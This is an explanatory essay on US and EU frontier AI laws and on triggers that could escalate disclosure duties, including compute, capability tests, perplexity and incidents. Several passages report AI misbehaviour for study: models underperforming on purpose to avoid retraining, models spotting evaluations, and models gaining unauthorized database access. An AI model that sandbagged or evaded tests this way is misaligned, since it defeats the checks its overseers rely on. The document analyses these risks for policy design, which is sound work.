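# AI laws that escalate from disclosure to binding duties when set triggers are met

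## How frontier AI law began with disclosure, and what an escalating law adds

Frontier AI law regulates the most capable general-purpose models, which can write software, work through scientific problems and carry out long tasks on a computer. In the United States, it has so far come from the states. Between September 2025 and July 2026, California, New York and Illinois each enacted a law that requires the largest developers to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to the government. These laws mostly require disclosure, and they do not set a level of danger at which stricter rules would begin.

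An escalating law starts with light duties, usually disclosure, and states in advance the conditions (a dangerous capability, a serious incident, a date) under which heavier duties apply. Legislators have good reason to want such clauses, since AI changes faster than they can pass bills. It is much less clear that anyone can draft a condition that works when needed and that later legislatures will leave alone.

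The three states share most of their definitions. The wording comes from California's SB 53, which AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces in full. A frontier model is a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A safety framework (the statutes say "frontier AI framework") is a document in which a developer explains how it tests for catastrophic risks and what it will do when it finds them. A risk is catastrophic if a model could foreseeably contribute, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human supervision; or the model's escape from the control of its developer or user.

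### The evidence dilemma and the failure of SB 1047

Experts disagree about how near these dangers are. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), by Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, recorded that in mid-2025 some experts put them decades away, while others thought that harm to a whole society could come within months. The report calls the resulting problem the "evidence dilemma", a term from an international survey of AI safety led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. A legislature that acts on thin evidence may pass useless laws that are hard to undo. If it waits for strong evidence, that evidence may be the harm itself, especially if capabilities jump suddenly. According to the law firm Wiggin, the survey's 2026 edition describes the same dilemma, in which the technology moves quickly while evidence about new risks and ways to reduce them emerges slowly.

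SB 1047, a 2024 California bill by State Senator Scott Wiener, would have required developers of large AI models to adopt safeguards against catastrophic harm and would have created a state board to oversee them. Companies would also have had to be able to turn off models under their direct control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). The bill also placed obligations on auditors and on firms that supply computing power. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS, contrasts this broader scope with later laws that apply only to developers.

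Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that the bill picked out models by cost and size, which could give the public "a false sense of security" while smaller, specialized models proved just as dangerous. He also would not accept a scheme without "an empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting. His objection about size looks weaker in hindsight, because the law he signed a year later still picks out models by training computation, though it demands less of their developers.

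Newsom then asked three scholars, Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes, to lead a study of how California should govern the technology. It appeared in June 2025 under the motto "trust but verify" and drew on historical cases. Tobacco companies had suppressed independent research, and oil companies had misrepresented what they knew about the climate, so the public was late to learn what the companies already knew. Bommasani and colleagues were careful not to accuse AI companies of the same motives, but they argued that developers know most about their own models, so policy should draw on that expertise while giving outsiders the means to check it. They recommended public disclosure, protection for whistleblowers, access for outside evaluators and a system for reporting harmful events, largely to generate evidence for later policy.

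The working group also held that evidence includes modeling and reasoned prediction as well as harm that has already happened. Some new evidence emerged while the group was writing. In April 2025, OpenAI reported that its models were close to being able to help novices create known biological threats. In May, Anthropic put extra safeguards on Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model needed them. The working group recorded both disclosures and did not endorse any particular bill.

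### Three laws on one template

California enacted SB 53 on September 29, 2025, exactly a year after the veto, and the legislature cited the report in its findings. New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, but in an accompanying memorandum she objected to broad obligations "without adequate specificity" (quoted in the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*, 2026). In March 2026 she signed the promised rewrite, New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which repealed the original article and replaced it with one close to California's law. The new article takes effect on January 1, 2027.

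Illinois followed on July 6, 2026, when Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, highlight its new requirement that large developers retain an independent third party every year to audit their compliance. That duty does not begin until 2028 under the enacted text, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*.

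| Law | Who must comply | What developers publish | What developers report to the state |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 training operations, with fuller duties for those above $500 million in annual revenue | A transparency report with each new model; large developers add a safety framework and summaries of their risk assessments | Critical safety incidents within 15 days; large developers add regular summaries of risks from their internal use of models |
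| New York RAISE Act (as amended) | Same thresholds, for models developed, deployed or operating in New York | Same as California | Same as California, but incidents within 72 hours; large developers also file an ownership statement |
| Illinois SB 315 | Same thresholds | Same as California, with the framework and an annual audit report due from 2028 | Same as New York |

The penalties are modest for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million per violation, and New York and Illinois up to $3 million for repeat violations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) still describes the shared template as a de facto national standard, because developers of the most advanced models will operate in all three states.

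The safety framework indirectly creates a kind of trigger. Each large developer must describe the capability thresholds it uses to identify catastrophic risk and the mitigations it applies, and must then follow its framework. In New York, the attorney general can seek penalties from a company that violates its own framework. But the company chooses the thresholds and may lawfully change any it finds inconvenient, as long as it publishes the revised framework and a justification within 30 days.

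### The case for disclosure first

The main argument for starting with disclosure is that too little was known to choose which safeguards to require. In 2025 the industry had no settled way to test whether a model was dangerous, and Anthropic's *The need for transparency in Frontier AI* (2025) warned that rigid government standards would be counterproductive because evaluation methods go out of date within months. A legislature can require developers to disclose their safeguards without knowing which ones are right, and the disclosures may show whether further regulation is warranted. Anthropic added that a legal duty would stop companies from withdrawing disclosures they had been making voluntarily.

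Politics also favored starting with disclosure. A CSIS comparison that runs to June 2026 found that the most demanding state proposals had failed, while those that mirrored industry practice became law. None of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan kept SB 1047's shutdown duty. The first version of RAISE and, for a time, SB 53 required an outside evaluation, but legislators removed the requirement from both. Disclosure therefore came first partly because little else could pass, and not only because of the argument from evidence.

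It is also unclear how much evidence the laws will produce, and how soon. Developers may redact what they publish to protect trade secrets or security. All three states exempt incident reports from public-records requests. Officials will instead release anonymized summaries once a year, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. The reports that developers must publish with each new model will come sooner, but their contents depend on what each developer chose to test.

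### If-then commitments

A different answer to the dilemma, the if-then commitment, was already circulating before any of these laws passed. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea in 2023, described it in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In such a commitment, a developer agrees that if a model has capability X, mitigations Y must be in place, and that it will delay release or further development until they are.

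In his worked example, the "if" is a tripwire capability, a model's ability to advise a malicious actor well enough to give them a substantial chance of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The "then" is that the developer may deploy the model only where a determined user would reliably fail to extract such advice, and must store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to get them. A developer that cannot do this should not deploy the model, or even keep it. Later that year, *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (Karnofsky 2024) proposed six future capabilities that might deserve this kind of advance planning.

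Much of the appeal is that people can sign the commitment without agreeing on when, or whether, the tripwire capability will arrive. Someone who expects it next year can sign because the commitment will soon bring in serious safeguards, and someone who expects it never to arrive can sign because the commitment will then require little more than running some tests. A group of scholars writing on evidence-based AI policy called for a blueprint that would map conditions, such as specific capabilities or demonstrated harms, to candidate policy responses. The news outlet Transformer pointed out how closely this resembled Karnofsky's scheme.

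Karnofsky thought that regulators might eventually enforce if-then commitments, but most discussion in 2024 was about voluntary ones. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic had published fairly detailed frameworks of this kind, though Google DeepMind's did not yet specify which mitigations applied at each capability level. The state laws then required companies to publish their own triggers and responses, but did not set any themselves.

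### "The risks are clearly here"

In June 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, declared the first stage over, though he still defends having begun with transparency in *Policy on the AI Exponential*. In 2023 and 2024, he writes, nobody could tell what form the risks would take, and laws written ahead of time might have created pointless paperwork while missing the real dangers. Drawing on Anthropic's experience with its own voluntary policy, he thinks it very likely that under a fixed list of safety requirements, 95% of the compliance effort will go to unimportant items, and the list will turn out to omit some of the largest risks. A company can revise such a list far more easily than a legislature can amend a statute.

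Amodei changed his view mainly because of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that can reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help. He takes it as proof that AI models now matter strategically to nations, and he thinks biological risks may soon follow. He therefore wants rules modeled on aviation safety that would require outside testing of the most powerful models and let the government block unsafe ones.

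Amodei runs a company that such rules would bind and might favor over smaller rivals, so his word alone is not enough evidence. But a Carnegie Endowment study of how California is implementing SB 53 supports the factual part of his case. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) finds that once-hypothetical risks have now been documented, including models that exploited unknown software flaws and gained unauthorized access to outside databases.

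People drew quite different conclusions from much the same facts. After Mythos, the White House briefly explored a government review of the most capable models before release, then in June issued an order that made participation voluntary, as CSIS recounts. Illinois added audits, but only of compliance with a disclosure law. Singer, Bateman and colleagues call SB 53 a "critical first step" and want a stronger system of evaluation around it. Each of these responses is defensible, and the disclosure laws gave no basis for choosing between them, because no legislature had stated what evidence would be enough to require a response or what that response would be. California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of covered models and developers. New York's and Illinois's annual reports must include recommended changes to the law, "if any", but legislators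 in all three states can receive these recommendations without acting on them.

*Retroactive If-Then Commitments*, a post on the web forum LessWrong, takes the complaint further. It asks readers to imagine commitments people might have written in 2020, such as a pause if AI systems showed what looked like deception, and claims that models have since done or nearly done everything on the list. The claim deserves some skepticism, because the list comes from someone who already favors a pause and knows how events turned out, and because it relies heavily on near misses. Still, an unwritten condition binds nobody, and people who would have accepted it in 2020 can now sincerely say they had something worse in mind.

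Amodei's own proposal has the same gap at the next level of regulation. He foresees a time, "perhaps relatively soon", when the most powerful systems will look less like airplanes and more like weaponizable nuclear material, and stricter measures may be necessary. He does not say how anyone would recognize that this time had come.

### The five parts of an escalating law

A law that closed the gap would need five parts:

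1. A starting duty that applies from the outset, such as publishing a safety framework.
2. A trigger, meaning the stated condition that brings in something heavier.
3. A decision-maker, who determines whether that condition holds. This could be the developer, an auditor, an agency or a court.
4. A heavier duty, such as an audit, a required safeguard, a license or a limit on release.
5. A way back down, meaning a rule for lifting the heavier duty if the danger passes or the trigger fired in error.

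Karnofsky's weapons example has a good trigger and a demanding heavier duty, but it gives less detail on who decides whether the trigger has been met and how the duty can be lifted. A company that makes the commitment voluntarily also judges whether its own model has crossed the line, which is a conflict of interest when crossing it means delaying a product. Developers also need a procedure for getting the restriction lifted, because tests err in both directions. Karnofsky notes that a model can appear to have a dangerous capability when it has only memorized similar tasks from its training data. Without such a procedure, a developer in that position has a strong reason to fight the original finding.

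Many laws put more duties on some companies without being escalating laws in this sense. The three state laws, for example, add duties once a developer's revenue passes $500 million, but revenue is a poor guide to danger. A company with revenue of $400 million and a model that could help build a biological weapon would have fewer duties than a company above the threshold with a harmless model. The threshold would also stay the same if every model on the market became far more dangerous. Illinois comes closer because its audits begin on a date fixed in the act, which is a simple kind of trigger, but they will begin whether or not models have become more dangerous.

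New York's RAISE Act instead leaves escalation to official discretion. The office that administers it may consider additional reporting or publication requirements if it determines that they would help safety and transparency. No finding obliges the office to act, and the power as written covers only further disclosure. Discretion has an advantage over a written trigger, because an alert official can respond to a danger that no legislator foresaw. Fixed lists can miss such dangers, which is the problem Amodei describes. But an administration that dislikes regulation can leave the power unused for years without repealing anything.

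## Triggers based on what a model can do

Nobody can measure danger directly, so a legislature that wants stricter duties to begin when models become dangerous has to measure a substitute. The main candidates are the computation used to train a model, its results on tests for dangerous abilities, its score on a general measure of capability, and the share of AI research that AI performs.

Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis of the July 2025 draft of California's bill, lists what the attorney general would have had to weigh before changing the definition of a covered developer: whether a company could tell before training that the law would apply to it, how complicated the question was, and whether anyone outside the company could verify the answer. These standards are useful for choosing a trigger, but a trigger for heavier duties also has to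 track the danger itself, and the measures that best meet the standards tend to be the least accurate guides to danger.

| Measure | Who can measure it | When it warns | How to get around it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | The developer, with cloud companies as a check | Before training starts | Train more efficiently, or count fewer operations |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | The developer or an outside evaluator | During or after training | Test weakly, or let the model underperform |
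| General capability index | Outside researchers | Usually after release | Hold back on the benchmarks behind the index |
| Perplexity (skill at predicting text) | The developer, or an auditor with access | During the first stage of training | Worsen the score without weakening the model |
| Share of AI research done by AI | The developer, or evaluators working inside it | Before the next model exists | Define "research" narrowly, or redact the evidence |

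### Training compute

Regulators count training compute in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual arithmetic steps a computer performs. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025) explain in *International Agreements on AI Safety* that models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and that compute depends on physical chips from a concentrated supply chain, so governments can detect and count it. Developers also have to plan a large training run well before it starts, so compute gives regulators more notice than any other measure. The cloud companies that rent out chips could check the developer's figures.

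The EU AI Act sets its threshold at 10^25 operations, while the three US state laws set theirs ten times higher, at 10^26. In the states, the threshold mostly determines which models a disclosure law covers. In the EU, every developer of a general-purpose model already has documentation duties, and crossing 10^25 adds the heavier duties of adversarial testing, systemic risk mitigation, incident reporting and cybersecurity.

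The EU threshold creates only a presumption. Under Article 51 of the Act, a general-purpose model is classified as posing systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations has them. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. In the same notice, the developer may argue that, exceptionally, the model's specific characteristics mean it poses no systemic risk. The developer must prove this, and if the Commission rejects the argument, the classification stands.

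The Commission can also designate a model that falls below the threshold, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists. The criteria in Annex XIII include the number of parameters, the size and quality of the training data, benchmark results, the model's autonomy and access to tools, and its reach in the European market. A model with 10,000 registered business users in that market is presumed to have a high impact. The developer of a designated model can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new and objective reasons.

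Any fixed threshold will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones, and the Act sensibly has a procedure for correcting each mistake. The procedure for harmless models is more dependable, because the companies that make them have a strong incentive to file a rebuttal. A dangerous model below the threshold goes uncaught unless an official decides to pursue it.

More models will escape that way as time passes, because developers keep learning to get the same ability from less compute. If an ability takes C operations to reach today, and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, then after t years it takes

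C(t) = C / g^t

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the compute needed for a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months, which makes g about 2.8. At that rate, an ability that takes 10^26 operations now will take about 3.5 × 10^25 in a year and less than 10^25 after about 2.2 years. Their estimate was uncertain, and the same tenfold drop takes 17 months at the fast end of their range and nearly four years at the slow end. Their data stopped in 2023, before the current methods of training models to reason.

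Newer evidence suggests that the American threshold is already failing. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish disclosed that most of the Claude models the company released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier of AI ability. According to a Chinese news report, IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), he attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms and expects it to speed up as AI takes over more of the research on algorithms, so g may be rising.

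Anthropic's figure includes the later stages of training, as backslashN (2026) pointed out on LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform*, so the models it covers fall below the threshold even when fine-tuning is counted, as the state definitions require. Many models that a layperson would call frontier models are therefore not frontier models under the laws of California, New York or Illinois. The largest may still be, since the disclosure covers only "most" models, and a commenter on the same post guessed that Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models exceed the threshold.

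McCandlish thinks a rule with 10^26 as its only test will miss some capable models. He cites an incident involving the model-sharing site Hugging Face that, he says, escaped regulation for this reason. Since June, Anthropic has proposed lowering the line for large developers to 10^25. The company believes it trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the change could cover more of its own models than of theirs. That makes the proposal easier to trust than most industry advice on thresholds. But at a g of 2.8, a tenfold cut gains only a little over two years. Lennart Heim and Leonie Koessler, whose work Scholefield and colleagues review, think regulators may need to revise such thresholds as often as every couple of months. Few legislatures could revise them that often, so an agency would have to do it.

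Companies can also stay under a compute threshold by changing how they count. In 2023 the policy researchers Toner and Fist compared the problem to a US rule that makes banks report transactions above $10,000, which led many customers to split large payments into smaller ones. Heavier duties would give AI developers a similar reason to define a training run narrowly. Experts also disagree about what the count should include. Some would count only pretraining, the first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text. Others would add later training, and some would add the compute a model uses while answering. Caputo (2025) warned early, in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, that laws assumed pretraining scale was the route to more capable AI just as companies were turning to models that reason at length before they answer. Such reasoning can make a model considerably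 more capable without adding to its training compute.

Compute is still useful. The California working group concluded, in a passage quoted in the committee's analysis, that compute thresholds may work best as an "initial filter to cheaply screen" for developers who deserve more scrutiny. Bommasani and colleagues added that legislators should provide for replacing a metric as well as updating its value. The draft of SB 53 partly did this by letting the attorney general revise the definition every year. But it barred the attorney general from adding developers that were poorly funded or well behind the frontier, which are the ones a compute threshold will miss next because efficiency is rising so fast. Even after finding that such developers might create substantial catastrophic risk, the attorney general could only send the legislature a proposal.

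### Tests for dangerous abilities

A test for a specific ability measures something much closer to what legislators worry about. Evaluators ask the model to plan the steps of making a pathogen or to break into a computer network, for example, and compare its performance with a capability threshold. Developers already run such tests. Google reported that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an "early warning alert threshold" for cyberattacks. This alert is set below what Google calls a critical capability level, at which a model could cut the cost of high-impact attacks by a factor of ten or more. Google thought that revisions within a few months might reach that level. The main weakness of testing as an early warning is that nobody can test a model before it exists. Setting an alert below the critical level makes up for this.

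The July 2025 draft of SB 53 came close to making developers' own capability thresholds a legal trigger. The bill's author agreed to amendments requiring large developers to state the thresholds they used, publish the results of any threshold tests when they released a model, and disclose the mitigations they had applied. Developers would also have had to tell the attorney general the first time a model crossed certain thresholds they had designated. The committee argued that outside experts could then test models against the same thresholds and check the developers' reports. The enacted law kept the duty to describe thresholds but not the duty to report a first crossing.

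Even in the draft, the developer wrote the threshold. That is tolerable in a disclosure law, where the company loses little by being candid. If crossing the threshold triggered an audit or a ban on release, the company would gain by setting it higher or wording it so loosely that no court could tell when a model had crossed it. Google would have had to consider whether to keep an early-warning threshold at all. Thresholds that are informative today could stop being informative once the law attached such duties to them, and two companies with equally dangerous models could face different duties because one had set its threshold more cautiously.

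Kwon and Casper (2026), in *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation*, find the same weakness in rules about models that companies use only in-house. SB 53 does not define using a model "extensively" within a company, a term that helps determine when duties apply. It also does not specify which changes to a system require an updated disclosure between reporting periods. In the EU, developers must reassess a systemic-risk model when its capabilities change materially, but they decide for themselves what is material to their safety justification. A company may fine-tune an internal model continuously, with no release date to prompt retesting.

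An agency could write the thresholds instead, but it would still depend on tests that are not very good. Scholefield and colleagues note that small changes to the wording of a prompt can significantly alter a model's score, and that nobody can anticipate every ability that might cause harm. The UK's AI Security Institute has acknowledged that its evaluations cannot certify a system as safe. Righetti, whom Scholefield and colleagues cite, argues that a model that fails a test for a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes is not necessarily dangerous, since answering exam questions about biology is much easier than helping a novice build a weapon. Righetti would like to see conclusive tests, such as a randomized trial of whether non-experts with access to the model could make a bioweapon. Miotti and Wasil, who have proposed a treaty to cap training compute, would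 require developers to show that a model is safe. If a test is inconclusive, the heavier duty would begin under their approach but not under Righetti's.

Righetti's distinction also assumes that a model does as well as it can on a test. In a 2025 experiment, Joe Needham and colleagues asked models to tell which of 1,000 prompts and transcripts came from evaluations and which came from real use. On a scale where 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83, against 0.92 for humans. The ability to spot a test does not prove that a model will behave differently in one. But a capability trigger attaches a penalty to a high score, and Apollo Research reported in December 2024 that models can respond to a similar penalty. Several models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did worse on arithmetic questions after they read that a high score would lead to retraining that removed the skill.

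The models in those experiments are now old, and the problem has probably grown. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), expects models to recognize more often that they are in a test or in training. He also expects the main current methods of auditing a model's alignment to get worse. A statute that relies on capability tests should therefore require evaluators to try to draw out hidden ability, for example by training the model further on the task. How well such a rule works depends on the evaluator's access to the model, because an outsider who can only type in questions cannot do this training.

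### A treaty that combines compute and testing

Compute gives early but inaccurate warning, while tests are generally more accurate but come later, so an obvious design uses compute to decide when tests are needed. Scholefield and colleagues propose a "conditional AI safety treaty" that works this way. Above a compute threshold, developers would have to submit to audits of their models, security and governance. Public AI safety institutes would evaluate each model during development, at intervals they had approved and with access to its inner workings. If an institute found the risk unacceptable, the country concerned would have to ensure that development paused. The institutes would also set and revise the compute threshold and decide how to calculate it.

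Most other treaty proposals also start from a compute threshold, ranging from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. Some set several thresholds. Tolga Bilge's proposal, for example, would reserve models above 10^23 operations for a joint international laboratory and ban anything above 2.5 × 10^25. Fixed thresholds like these take less judgment to apply, but they would ban a model above the limit even if everyone agreed it was harmless. The conditional treaty sets no fixed limit. A developer can keep scaling as long as the institutes remain convinced that the risk is acceptable, and it may have to convince them with a structured argument called a safety case.

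The proposal leaves "unacceptable" for the institutes to define, so the hardest part of the drafting remains undone. It also relies heavily on tests that the institutes themselves say cannot certify safety. The proposal acknowledges that the treaty would need both the United States and China to be effective. The Anthropic disclosure adds a further difficulty. backslashN called the figures "really bad news" for agreements that rely on verifying compute, because developers may soon be able to train dangerous models on clusters too small for anyone to monitor. backslashN hopes this is a misunderstanding, but the arithmetic above suggests it is not. A treaty could still slow down the developers with the most chips.

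### Capability indices and the perplexity proposal

Tests for particular dangers miss any that no one thought to test for. General measures of capability avoid that problem, but they give only a vague idea of what the danger is. The best known is probably the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* reports that the best score grew almost twice as fast over two years as over the previous two. The change came in April 2024, about when developers turned to reasoning models, and would have been hard to detect by counting compute.

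Independent researchers calculate the index, usually after a model is public, which is late for a trigger meant to prevent harm. The index is also imprecise. Epoch AI scores Gemini 3 Pro at 154, with a confidence interval from about 151.5 to 158.4. The frontier has been rising by 16.6 points a year, so the interval covers about five months of progress, and a company could dispute in court any threshold that fell inside it. The scores do not measure danger, so a model that is good at virology can have the same score as one that is good at geometry.

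In November 2026 Pachocki proposed a different general measure, perplexity. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next token (a word or part of a word). Its loss on a text of N tokens is

L = −(1/N) Σ log p(xᵢ)

where p(xᵢ) is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 2 is, on average, as unsure as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens, and lower numbers are better. Developers can measure it as soon as pretraining is under way, before the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which rewards teach the model to solve problems and act as an assistant.

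Pachocki argues that surprising new abilities come mainly from better prediction. He expects more "transformative capabilities" as models reach a log-perplexity of roughly 0.68 to 0.70, but says he does not know what they will be or whether anyone is testing for them. He wants developers to agree on "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, and to commit to not crossing each limit until they can understand and monitor AI behavior well enough to meet a concrete milestone. His example of a milestone is a successor to the current practice of reading a model's written reasoning for signs of trouble. The proposal is a voluntary if-then commitment that, unusually, includes the condition for lifting the restriction.

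Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea and published his company's loss figures, but he sees three drawbacks, which 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) sets out with his numbers. Loss does not reflect anything a model learns from reinforcement learning. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on a general capability measure. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but also a lower score, 137 to 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

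Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond. A developer could easily change its training so that the loss figure got worse but the model did not. A developer that complied in good faith could shift its effort to reinforcement learning, which Kaplan thinks is more likely than the stage covered by the trigger to produce models that depart from what people intend. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents.

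Two pieces of evidence help show the size of the first gap. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that OpenAI's pretraining scores barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, then improved sharply from GPT-5.3 onward. Except for GPT-4.5, which was a larger model, nearly all of the company's progress in between came from training after pretraining and the shift to reasoning models. A perplexity trigger set between GPT-4 and GPT-4.5 would have caught GPT-4.5 and probably missed the reasoning models released before and after it. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* estimates, from 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026, that capability at the same perplexity rose by 6.9 index points a year, against 13.3 for the open-weight frontier as a whole. If that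 carried over to the leading closed models, a cap on perplexity could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is not sure that it would, especially under a cap, when companies would put all their effort into the methods that remained unrestricted.

Differences in how companies split text into tokens are a manageable obstacle to comparing their models. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses more tokens per word than OpenAI, which makes its models look better per token than they are. Ivanov's figures already correct for this, and Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, think a third party could fairly easily run every model on the same set of texts.

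Cheating is harder to rule out. Larsen and colleagues imagine a model that never writes the letter Z. It could be extremely capable, yet its perplexity would be infinite because it gives zero probability to a letter that does occur. Auditors would notice a trick that crude, but to catch a subtler one they would have to read the training code and data and try to bring out abilities the company had deliberately hidden. It may also be unclear whether a company is cheating, for example when it switches to a training method with a different objective.

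Larsen and colleagues also worry that researchers would keep finding better training methods without using them. If the limit were then relaxed or a company broke it, capability could jump almost to where it would have been without the limit. They still support the proposal, provided that a reasonable third party judges compliance. Pachocki did not say who would do this. The case for a perplexity limit is weakest if further reinforcement learning could turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which Larsen and colleagues find plausible. Models might then cross the most important threshold without any change in perplexity.

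### How much AI research AI performs

Besides loss, Kaplan would track the overall capability of finished models, their ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. He includes the last because he most wants to prevent AI systems from building ever more capable successors without human oversight. Amodei wants the law to address this too, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, recounts that his proposed principles for legislation include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, a short commentary on the exchange, argues that the share of development work done by AI deserves at least as much attention as the usual measures of performance.

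In principle, this trigger gives the earliest warning about future models because it concerns the process that will produce them. It would also have detected the algorithmic gains that compute thresholds miss. But the evidence is inside the company. Kwon and Casper point out that models used in-house generate no user reports, press coverage or outside research. A company may also give its internal models fewer safeguards and more access than the models it sells.

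It is also unclear what a trigger should measure. Kwon and Casper cite a statement by Amodei that AI wrote roughly 90% of Anthropic's internal code. A trigger based on AI's share of code would have been met at that level, but the figure gives little idea of who chose the experiments or how much faster the research went. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes to publish how much research AI performs, how well people oversee the actions of AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and verify the numbers.

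The evaluation nonprofit METR has already tried something similar and ran into problems that a statute could also face. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could freely share their broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were unsure which was right. A regulator with legal powers could demand to see such evidence but could not easily publish its reasons for a finding, and a company that lost would have plenty to argue on appeal. For now, the measure seems better suited to triggering closer inspection than to stopping a training run.

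### What mistakes cost

All of these measures will sometimes be wrong, so a legislature has to decide how much error it can accept. That depends on what the trigger sets off, as a worked example with invented numbers shows.

Suppose that 5% of new models are dangerous. A test catches 90% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 10% of the safe ones. Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 45 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 safe models. The probability that a flagged model is really dangerous is

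45 / (45 + 95) ≈ 32%

Most flagged models are safe, even though the test is right nine times out of ten, because safe models are so much more common.

Now let F be the cost of acting against a safe model and M the cost of failing to act against a dangerous one. If p is the probability that the model is dangerous, then acting needlessly costs (1 − p)F on average and failing to act costs pM. Acting pays when pM is larger, which simplifies to

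p > F / (F + M)

Suppose M is 20. An audit is cheap, so if its F is 1, it is worthwhile when p is above 1/21, or about 4.8%. Licensing is slow and expensive, so if its F is 10, it is worthwhile only when p is above 10/30, or about 33%. A flagged model with a p of 32% is well above the threshold for an audit but just below the threshold for licensing.

A statute that uses one threshold for both light and burdensome duties will get at least one of them badly wrong. Light duties, such as audits, should have low triggers, and legislatures should expect most of the models caught by them to be harmless. Audits of many safe companies therefore don't show that the trigger was too low.

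A lighter duty, such as an audit, can also supply the evidence for a heavier one, such as licensing. If the audit has the same error rates as the first test and its errors are independent, it will flag about 50 of the 140 flagged models again, and about 40 of those will be dangerous. The probability that a model flagged twice is dangerous is therefore 81%, far above the bar for licensing. For a model that the audit clears, the probability falls back to 5%, the same as for an untested model.

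However, the assumption that the test and the audit are independent may fail, because a model that recognizes tests and holds back could deceive both. If such behavior cut the share of dangerous models that the first test catches from 90% to 50%, 25 dangerous models would go unflagged, and an unflagged model would have about a 2.8% chance of being dangerous. That is below the threshold for an audit, so a law that relied on the test alone would leave those 25 models unexamined. It would be better to audit some unflagged models too, chosen by compute or at random.

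The result also depends heavily on M. Someone who considers a missed danger ten times worse, and so sets M at 200, would require a license above 4.8%, the point at which the original figures justified only an audit. Two legislators could therefore agree about every test result and still want very different triggers.

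## Triggers based on incidents

An incident is harder for a company to dispute than a capability test, and easier for voters to understand, because it is something a model has already done rather than an estimate of what it might do. California already makes developers report the worst incidents, and New York and Illinois will do the same from January 1, 2027. A legislature could make such a disclosure law escalate by adding one clause that requires the developer to accept an outside audit or new safeguards, for example, after a certain kind of report.

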